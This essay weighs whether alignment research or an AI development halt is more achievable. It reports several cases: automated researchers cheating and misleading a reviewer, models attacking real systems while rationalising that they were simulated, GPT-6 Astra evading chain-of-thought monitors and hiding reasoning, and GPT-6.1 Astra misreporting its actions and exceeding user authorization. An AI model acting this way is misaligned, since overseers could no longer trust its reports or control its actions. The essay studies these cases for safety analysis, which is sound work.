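What people should do depends heavily on how likely each level of difficulty is, so new evidence could change it. Some of the most hopeful recent evidence comes from using AI systems to do alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asks whether alignment can keep up with capabilities, and what people will do once models are smarter than they are.

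Chen, Wen and Kirchner partly answered the first question in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and had them work on ten known failures, including deception, flattering agreement with users, and giving in to requests designed to get around a model's safeguards. The models to be fixed were small (2 to 7 billion parameters). Five automated researchers worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the results.

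Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and scored a method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one of them scored zero overall. They also hid one benchmark from the automated researchers and ran audits in which another AI system invented new situations to provoke the bad behavior.

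The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven failures the researchers covered. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

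That comparison favors the automated researchers, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the automated result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. All ten methods also made the models worse at a test of following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and the check for lost capabilities was too coarse to rule out drops of that size. When the automated researchers optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize, a reminder that a model can learn to pass a test without losing the underlying fault.

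A smaller experiment is closer to what pessimists worry about, because a weaker model aligned a slightly stronger one. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the early model's score to 65% on an audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, the weaker and stronger models were only two points apart on the capability index the researchers used, at 156 and 158.

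A monitor caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the researcher reran the same model to get a better score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that checked its plans. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues point out that their systems weren't trying hard to escape detection, and that one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

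These results are good news about in-time difficulty. If much of the remaining work is finding training methods for faults that people can measure, AI systems can do it quickly and for about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human researchers. The results are much weaker evidence about intrinsic difficulty, because the study needed a benchmark to judge each method, and good scores can't settle the matter past level 3 of the *Ten Levels* scale. Chen and colleagues say that the results may not extend to research that is hard to check, and that new or rare failures have no benchmarks to optimize for.

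The study should therefore change people's estimates a little. If someone thinks such results had a 90% chance of appearing if alignment is tractable and a 60% chance if it is intractable, seeing them multiplies the odds that alignment is tractable by 1.5. The moderate planner's odds go from 3 to 1 in favor to 4.5 to 1 in favor, and the pessimist's go from 18 to 1 against to 12 to 1 against. The break-even point in the first table is 4 to 1 against, so neither has a reason to change plans.

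### Evidence from the newest models

Other evidence from 2026 comes from Anthropic's assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic restarted it from points in the transcript with clearer evidence that the internet was real, it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the context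 of the task, were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

Anthropic rated the models' conduct on a color scale from green to red, and gave Mythos 5 two reds and an orange. Claude Opus 4.7 got a green and two yellows, although it attacked a company it knew was real, because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

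Someone who thinks alignment is tractable can point out that the later models behaved better. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. The harmful actions look like faults that better training can reduce.

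A pessimist can point out that Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. Some of its newer monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. I think this is the more important finding for deciding what to plan for, since nearly every plan for moderately hard alignment depends on noticing problems before release. It also slightly weakens the August study, because that relied on audits too.

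GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a stronger example of the same difficulty. OpenAI called it the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" and reports that it is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. But when testers told it to evade monitoring, it could get past monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

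Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that the model Astra could solve math problems without writing anything down, including problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. When researchers told models to answer a question while writing out thoughts about something else, only Astra succeeded. It also seemed more likely to hide incriminating reasoning when it suspected someone was watching.

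OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. Most of its worrying results come from tests in which people asked for evasion, so they show what the model can do rather than what it tends to do. But one would expect a model to behave better and be harder to inspect whether alignment is going well or is going wrong at the upper levels of the scale. Better behavior is therefore weaker evidence that alignment is going well when people have lost a way to check the reasons for it.

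The companies' formal risk ratings don't settle which level of difficulty to plan for. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" category for cybersecurity, but that rating measures how much damage the model could do, not whether it is disposed to do it. Even a perfectly aligned model could be rated Critical, and a less capable one could be rated safe despite being badly misaligned.

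OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment than the company's previous model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that OpenAI dropped a release planned for October after internal tests found more deceptive behavior. The model sometimes inaccurately described what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorized without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

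The hopeful reading of OpenAI's reported decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra's release is that the tests worked and the company gave up a valuable product because of them, which counts against the claim that companies always give in to commercial pressure. The less hopeful reading is that more capable models don't reliably become better aligned, even when a company is trying to align them. In an earlier report, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI said the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

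Engadget adds that OpenAI will keep the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause of the problem, and use training that rewards the correct behavior. If the repaired model passes the tests that this one failed, it may be more honest or only better at passing tests. For a model of today's abilities, OpenAI can probably find out which by running more varied tests and watching what the model does in use. With a superintelligence, people might not survive watching it in use.

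## Whether a halt is any more achievable than alignment

Someone who leaves alignment research because it is unlikely to succeed needs to know whether a halt is more likely to. A halt would have to stop something that companies and governments badly want. One 2022 argument that a halt is at least as hopeless as alignment starts from virus research.

### Gain-of-function research as a trial run

Gain-of-function research makes viruses and other pathogens more dangerous, usually to learn how they might evolve or to prepare vaccines. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* quotes a commenter who told people hoping for a ban on AGI to seek a ban on this research first. The commenter argued that they would gain valuable experience if they succeeded and lose their "dangerous optimism" sooner if they failed.

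Nate Soares of MIRI made the argument at greater length in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022). In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists to treat government policy on biological risk as practice for AI. Biological risk looked like the easier case because a pandemic had just killed millions of people, governments often funded the dangerous research themselves, and hardly anyone had a financial interest in continuing it. AI has enormous commercial backing, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Soares wrote that, despite "valiant effort", people had achieved "approximately nothing" on biological risk policy.

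Others doubted that the effort had been so valiant. A commenter on the earlier essay supposed that banning AGI research was half as hard as alignment, and that banning gain-of-function research was a tenth as hard as banning AGI research. The gain-of-function ban would then be a twentieth as hard as alignment, so if 300 people work on alignment, a proportionate campaign would need about 15. The commenter doubted that the community had put in enough work to win even this easier ban. On another forum, readers of *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* asked who was building public support for pandemic preparedness. One replied that they knew of nobody working on it "really seriously", and another named a group that turned out to have suspended its operations.

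A defender of the comparison likened a ban on gain-of-function virus research to the simplified problems that MIRI studied on the way to full alignment. The ban would be easier to achieve than a halt to AI, but a campaign for it would run into many of the same obstacles. The essay's author replied that other alignment researchers hadn't waited for MIRI to solve its problems before starting their own work, and that if campaigners needed eight years to win the ban, it might then be too late to start on AI.

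The US government has since done part of what Soares thought it wouldn't do. A May 2025 executive order directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The detailed rules followed in July 2026, in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. They prohibit federal funding for work intended to produce, or that substantially risks producing, any of seven outcomes that could seriously harm society, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. Researchers must certify that their proposals don't include such work. If they later fail to recognize and report it, they can lose federal funding for up to five years. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping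 High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health called this the first explicit prohibition.

The policy falls well short of a global ban. According to one of its footnotes, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law, because the rules apply only to institutions that receive federal money. The policy encourages other countries to stop but cannot require them to. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the rules were due to take effect in mid-November 2026, and that the American Society for Microbiology expected them to weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

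The ban also came about in a way neither side had imagined in 2022. According to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*, experts had argued for years in journals and government agencies, and in May 2024 the government issued a framework meant to balance benefits and risks. Then Donald Trump won the presidency again, with advisers who wanted to end the research. The ban reversed the policy of his first administration, which had lifted an earlier pause on funding in 2017.

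Soares's evidence is therefore out of date, and governments do sometimes act on such warnings. But more than six years after the pandemic began, the result is a funding rule in one country. An equivalent rule for AI would do almost nothing, because private companies fund most frontier AI.

### Earlier bans

Even if governments had failed completely on viruses, that would have been only one case. Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, replied to *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* that a government can be competent at one task and incompetent at an easier one. He suggested that this might leave a 10% chance of sane policy on AGI, and asked for examples of governments handling comparable problems well. The cases raised included nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and human cloning.

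| Technology | What the ban forbids | Who checks | How AI differs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons (treaty of 1968) | Countries without nuclear weapons may not acquire them, but five countries kept theirs | The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and accounts for nuclear material | The leading powers would have to stop too |
| Chemical weapons (treaty of 1993) | Nobody may develop, make, store or use them | International inspectors visit factories and watch countries destroy their stocks | AI is much more useful to the countries that would give it up |
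| Biological weapons (treaty of 1972) | Nobody may develop, make or store them | The treaty has no inspectors | Frontier AI needs huge data centers, which are harder to hide than a laboratory |
| Human cloning | Many national laws, and a nonbinding UN declaration of 2005, oppose cloning people | National regulators, where they exist | Few people want to clone a person, while many companies want better AI |

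The nuclear treaty is the most encouraging of these, because many countries had good reasons to want the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have it in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. One of Soares's commenters attributed this partly to the United States and the Soviet Union. Both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and both could put pressure on the governments they protected. They kept building their own weapons, and the Soviet arsenal roughly quadrupled in the two decades after 1968. A halt to AI would require the United States and China to immediately accept a restriction on themselves, which the United States and the Soviet Union put off doing.

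Countries did give up chemical weapons they already had, and they finished destroying their declared stocks in 2023. The same commenter thought this was possible because gas had failed to break the stalemate of the First World War and had lost most of its value in wars between major powers. Even so, Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined the treaty in 2013.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the worst precedent for relying on promises. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then secretly expanded a weapons program that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. An AI treaty without inspections could fail in the same way, although a secret AI project might be harder to hide because it would need far more electricity and equipment.

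Another commenter remembered the researcher Anders Sandberg summarizing his work on bans as "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". That fits chemical weapons, human cloning, and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which companies could replace fairly easily. It fits nuclear weapons much less well, so a halt to AI may not be impossible, but AI is more profitable than any of these. The examples also make bans look easier than they are, since people tend to remember the treaties that exist and forget the ones nobody managed to negotiate.

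### Support for modest rules

Most AI laws in the United States only require companies to test, report or take other precautions. California's SB 1047 would have gone further. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it might have worked like a moratorium on any model whose developer couldn't show that it was reasonably safe. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which relies mainly on disclosure.

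In the 2026 midterm elections, two networks of super PACs (committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts) fought over AI regulation. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million to promote light federal regulation. Its donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million on candidates who wanted stricter regulation.

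Forty-one of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future reached Congress, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that the group lost most of the competitive races it entered. Its most prominent victory came in a June primary, when it spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, although Public First spent $15 million to support him. The industry's largest general-election bet was on the Republican senator Darline Graham (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Two pro-industry committees spent $4.8 million supporting her, but she lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made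 Big Tech a foil*).

By then the industry was already more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the AI super PACs changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. According to Sledge's figures, cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the two largest networks put $50.7 million into primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees objected. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertising to support Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he later came out in favor of state AI regulation.

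None of this money was spent for or against a halt. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a main point of dispute is whether a single national system should override state laws. Both networks promote AI, and one of the main donors on the stricter side runs a company that builds it. Public First's victories are good news for people who want transparency laws, but both networks might oppose a serious campaign for a halt.

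Voters' answers are also hard to interpret. An NBC exit poll found that two-thirds of voters thought AI would harm society more than help it. In other exit polling, 56% called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in how they voted. Yet HR NEWS wrote shortly before the election that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their vote. These results may be compatible, because someone who wouldn't name AI as their main concern can still agree that it matters when a pollster asks about it. But people who expect AI to do harm could want any policy from better job training to a worldwide ban.

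Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centers. HR NEWS attributes the opposition more to electricity bills than to abstract fears. Although this looks more like a vote to stop building AI, many of the voters might be satisfied if companies built the data centers somewhere else.

Turning public worry into even modest federal laws will be difficult. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever passed. So far, the White House has offered an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

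### Support for slowing down

Fewer people have asked for AI development to slow down, but in 2026 they included many of the people building AI. Employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July, and Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September.

Amodei proposed three steps: letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic committed to the first step and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Outside evaluators might find a reason to slow down, but their presence doesn't by itself slow development. Both companies put off the steps that would slow them down until others agreed.

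OpenAI did slow down somewhat on its own. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models. In September, after further incidents with its AI agents, OpenAI announced a broader pause and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, Associated Press, 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

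These pauses count against the prediction that no leading company would ever stop work for safety. However, OpenAI chose when to stop and will decide when its safeguards are good enough. It paused in response to particular failures that it expected to fix. Someone who thinks alignment needs decades of new theory wants a halt that continues after companies have fixed the visible problems, and a company has much less reason to agree to that. A company that pauses for a year while its competitors keep going may also lose most of its influence over what happens next.

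Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further than most executives in describing the danger. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports an essay of November 2026 in which he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He called on researchers to leave the "default path". People who agree with all of this can still disagree about whether to slow down, build AI differently, or stop.

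President Trump opposes even a slowdown. He has said that the United States rejects "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, which is his administration's name for AI in general. He calls the technology "almost completely good", though he also says that people have to watch it and be careful. His position could change, as it did on gain-of-function research. But that reversal meant giving up some government grants, while slowing AI would mean restraining some of the country's most valuable companies and an industry that he regards as an American advantage over China.

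### Support for a verified halt

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the best-known public demand for something like a halt. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can do it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 100,000 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

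The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. Sixty-four percent said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The survey addressed a halt much more directly than the exit polls did, but the 64% combines two different answers, and almost anyone might accept the condition "until it is proven safe." The survey also didn't mention the drawbacks of a halt, such as the loss of better medicines, foreign inspectors in American data centers, or the possibility that China would cheat. Support for policies with serious drawbacks usually falls when pollsters mention them, so 64% is probably near the upper end of what a campaign could rely on.

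A few politicians have gone as far as the statement. In November 2026, just after her party, the Democrats, won the House, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said that this couldn't wait until 2027. Miller and colleagues quote more typical promises from other Democrats, to protect jobs and lives from "AI billionaires" and to send technology executives many subpoenas. A House majority can hold hearings that make a halt easier to discuss, but it can't negotiate a treaty.

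Diplomacy between the US and China is the most relevant evidence on whether a verified halt is achievable, because no halt would work without both countries. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI, which the White House said would take place by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) adds that the talks would cover both risks and benefits, and that the countries would set up a channel for AI incidents. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026). This suggests that China didn't see the talks as a step towards a halt.

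Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement. China's state news agency quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should make sure AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

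MIRI argues in a memo that China is willing to engage on global AI governance, citing Chinese statements going back to 2017. These statements are evidence against the claim that negotiation is pointless because China would never take part. But a government can sincerely want global rules and still refuse to let foreign inspectors count its chips, and so far neither China nor the United States has publicly offered to allow such inspections.

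The Cold War gives some idea of how far a dialogue might lead. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests the same year and the non-proliferation treaty five years later, but didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. If the AI dialogue developed at that pace, the first limit on the two leading powers would arrive in 2035. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless governments act to delay it.

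The American political calendar also leaves little time for a halt. Trump's term ends in January 2029. If he doesn't change his mind and the 2030 date is about right, his successor would have one or two years to negotiate a halt, get it through the Senate and start inspections.

### How far modest rules predict a halt

Governments that couldn't pass a disclosure law would probably never agree to a halt, but those that could pass one may still be unlikely to agree to a halt. The table illustrates this with invented figures for someone who initially gives a halt a 5% chance.

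| What happens first | Chance of seeing it if a halt is coming | Chance of seeing it if no halt is coming | Chance of a halt after seeing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding national laws on testing and disclosure | 95% | 70% | 7% |
| A slowdown that the leading companies agree on and keep to | 80% | 25% | 14% |
| The United States and China inspect each other's data centers | 50% | 3% | 47% |

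Passing national laws would barely raise the estimated chance of a halt, because such laws are fairly likely whether or not a halt follows. But if governments never managed to pass them, the chance would fall below 1% on the same figures. Campaigners therefore have more reason to worry about losing a fight over modest rules than to celebrate winning one. By this standard, the 2024 veto was a bad sign, though only a small one because milder laws soon followed, and the midterms were a fairly small good sign.

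The figures could overstate the value of modest rules. Voters who see Congress pass an AI law may conclude it has dealt with the problem, and companies that have adapted to one set of rules may fight harder against the next. But reporting requirements also create offices, experts and records that a stricter regime would need. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether people see the laws as a first step or as a complete solution.

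Modest rules also avoid the obstacles that make a halt hard. A state can require companies to publish safety plans without consulting China, inspecting foreign data centers or asking anyone to give up a future product. A slowdown would remove some of the companies' own resistance, but only the last row of the table involves the leading powers accepting checks on each other, and nothing of that kind has happened so far.

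The AI Futures Project's estimates for its Plan A together imply roughly a 2–8% chance that the agreement happens and survives ten years in good condition. Some supporters of a halt may think even this is too optimistic. For someone who gives alignment a 3% chance without a halt, such an agreement is about as likely as a technical solution, or perhaps somewhat more likely. That chance is high enough to take the campaign for a halt seriously, but the difference is too small to decide where the next person should work.

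## Whether harder alignment makes a halt easier to win

The comparison so far has treated the chance of solving alignment and the chance of winning a halt as independent, but the same facts could affect both. If alignment is too hard for researchers to solve, that difficulty might also frighten governments into a halt, which would then be more likely than the history of treaties suggests. Or it might lead to a disaster so sudden or so well hidden that governments never get a reason to act.

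### How difficulty could help

When alignment is hard, AI systems may misbehave in public before they are powerful enough to do irreparable damage. Parikh lists a clear trigger among the conditions for a moratorium, which could be a significant warning shot or agreement on how to measure risk and how much of it is unacceptable. If AI systems were easy to align, there would be fewer such triggers and less need for them.

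If alignment is hard, the usual objection to stopping, that it lets a rival win, is also weaker, because winning is worth little if the winner can't control the system. For this reason, a member of MIRI's staff has warned against emphasizing what malicious people could do with superintelligence. Anyone who believes a hostile government could use it to get its way will probably conclude that their own government could too, and should build it first.

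The military advantage that makes superintelligence seem worth racing for may also be a reason to doubt that anyone could control it. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that the argument for racing assumes this advantage would be decisive, even over every rival AI system. A lead that large probably requires very rapid improvement, perhaps because AI has automated its own development. But rapid improvement leaves little time to invent methods of control, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is more likely in the scenarios where winning looks most valuable, though they take no position on how likely it is overall.

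### How difficulty could hurt

Alignment failures make a halt easier to win only if people see them. From the middle of the *Ten Levels* scale upwards, a misaligned system may behave well whenever someone is watching. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that experts disagree about whether people would detect misaligned AI before it took control. They also worry that apparent success at alignment would make governments complacent, just as decades without a nuclear war have led governments to behave as if deterrence will never fail.

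Soares is pessimistic for a related reason. He denies that alignment is extraordinarily hard on a technical level, and compares it to mastering an ordinary scientific field. But he thinks hardly anyone works on the hard parts, and he expects most people to see the need only when it is too late. If he is right, people's slowness to recognize the problem is a large part of what makes alignment hard to solve in time, and it would also delay a halt.

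Harder alignment also requires a longer halt. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has an 86% chance of lasting three years, a 60% chance of lasting ten, and less than a 5% chance of lasting sixty. A longer halt must also be stricter, because dangerous AI keeps getting cheaper to build. Inspectors can begin with a few hundred data centers, but may eventually have to watch much smaller computers. So harder alignment could make governments more willing to halt AI development, but still make a halt that is long and strict enough less likely.

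Finally, the sudden jump in ability that many pessimists expect would leave governments little time to react. Parikh thinks that AI has to improve slowly enough for society to react before a catastrophe, but fast enough that people don't get used to each small step, or "frog-boiled".

### Two states that can race or stop

A simple game shows how much the difficulty of alignment could change the incentives. Two states each choose to race to superintelligence or to stop. If both stop, each gets 50 points. If either state builds an aligned superintelligence, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 20. If either builds a misaligned one, both get −100. When both race, each is equally likely to win. The chance that the winner's system is aligned is *a*, as before.

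A state that races while the other stops expects 200*a* − 100 points. If both race, each expects 160*a* − 100. A state that stops while the other races expects 120*a* − 100.

| *a* | Race while the other stops | Both race | Stop while the other races | Both stop | Trust needed to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 90 | 52 | 14 | 50 | No amount is enough |
| 90% | 80 | 44 | 8 | 50 | No amount is enough |
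| 70% | 40 | 12 | −16 | 50 | 74% |
| 50% | 0 | −20 | −40 | 50 | 29% |
| 10% | −80 | −84 | −88 | 50 | 3% |

At 90%, racing is better for each state whatever the other does. A state that races gets 80 instead of 50 if the other stops, and 44 instead of 8 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 44, although both would prefer the 50 from stopping together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither state can rely on the other's promise to stop unless someone can detect and punish cheating. At 95%, both states would rather race than stop together, so the situation is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

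Below 75%, a state does best to stop if it expects the other to stop, because racing alone would score less than 50 points. Its decision therefore depends on how much it trusts the other state to stop. Compared with racing, stopping gains 150 − 200*a* points if the other state stops and loses 40*a* if it doesn't. Stopping is therefore better when the chance of the other state stopping is above 40*a*/(150 − 160*a*), the threshold shown in the last column.

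A state will stop only if it is confident enough that its rival will too, and the confidence it needs falls quickly as alignment gets harder. A 70% threshold probably requires inspectors in data centers. At 10%, a state would stop even if it thought its rival probably wouldn't. Verification is easier in this range because it only has to reassure states that already want to stop.

But racing is still the better reply to a rival who is certain to race, no matter how hard alignment is. At 10%, a state that races expects −84 instead of −88, a gain of only four points. A government that is convinced its rival will never stop can therefore choose to race even if it fully understands the danger.

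The 75% threshold depends on how bad a catastrophe is. If a state counts extinction as −1,000 instead of −100, it should be willing to stop if its rival does too whenever *a* is below about 95%. Fear of losing to the rival makes a halt harder to win. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, as "Better dead than Red" implied in the Cold War. If losing to a safe winner is as bad as a catastrophe, the threshold stays at 75%, but at an *a* of 50% the trust needed rises from 29% to 50%.

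### When the states disagree about the danger

The result is different if the two states no longer agree about *a*, with a pessimist putting it at 40% and an optimist at 90%. The optimist races whatever the pessimist does. Knowing this, the pessimist expects −36 from racing and −52 from stopping, so it races too. One optimistic government is therefore enough to cause a race that the other thinks will probably kill everyone.

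The pessimist can prevent this without persuading the optimist that alignment is very hard. By its own estimate, the optimist gets 44 from a race between the two and 50 from a joint halt, so it should accept a halt if verification is good enough that neither can cheat. If the optimist's estimate rises above about 94%, it prefers the race, and the pessimist would have to persuade, pay or threaten it to get a halt.

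A more worrying disagreement arises if each state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose each thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and the other's has a 40% chance. Each then expects 60 points if it wins and −52 if it loses, so racing when the rival also races is worth 4 points, while letting the rival build alone is worth −52. The gain from racing is 56 points, compared with 16 for a state that puts both systems at 40%. Harder alignment reduces the temptation to race only if each government believes its own engineers will fail too.

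Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead of China so that it could use part of its lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that a government with such a lead might not want to use it for safety, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

They also question whether China is racing. China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people associated with the US have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing. In the game, a mistake about this can start a race. If *a* is 50%, an American official should race if they give China a 20% chance of stopping, but should stop if they give it a 40% chance. If the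 US races, China might have to race as well.

### What formal race models add

In the oldest of these models, harder alignment doesn't encourage restraint. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team whose capability minus safety level is highest wins, and its AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

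If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With two completely hostile teams and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. It rises to 80% with five such teams, and falls to zero if the enmity between two teams is halved. Surprisingly, if the two hostile teams know their own capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

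Full precautions always work in this model, so alignment is never hard. To make it hard, suppose a team with safety level *s* succeeds with probability *a* × *s* instead of *s*, where *a* is less than 1. Cutting safety then reduces the chance of success only *a* times as much as before, because the AI is less likely to work anyway. But beating a rival is also worth only *a* times as much. These two changes cancel, so every team takes the same precautions as before. If *a* is 10%, the two hostile teams still choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 95%. The added difficulty doesn't make them more careful because the model doesn't include the option to stop.

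*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), does let states wait. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker and safer version, or wait until it knows more. A disaster harms both states, and each would rather lose the race than suffer one.

The danger of the technology deters the states, at least in the safest outcome the model allows. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states use their most powerful version at every stage if each use carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, and neither ever uses it if the risk is above about 20%. The overall risk is therefore lowest when the technology is either very safe or very dangerous, and partial safety improvements can increase it. Cutting the risk of each use from 22% to 16% could make a disaster more likely,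 because the states would start taking a risk they had previously avoided.

The same thing can happen in the two-state game. If research raises *a* from 70% to 80%, a joint halt worth 50 to each state stops being stable, and they end up in a race worth 28. This counts against alignment research when *a* is in the middle of the range, though a further rise to 95% would leave both states better off than they were under the halt. In Stafford and colleagues' model, research is less likely to backfire in this way when the states are more hostile to each other, because hostile states would have taken the risk anyway.

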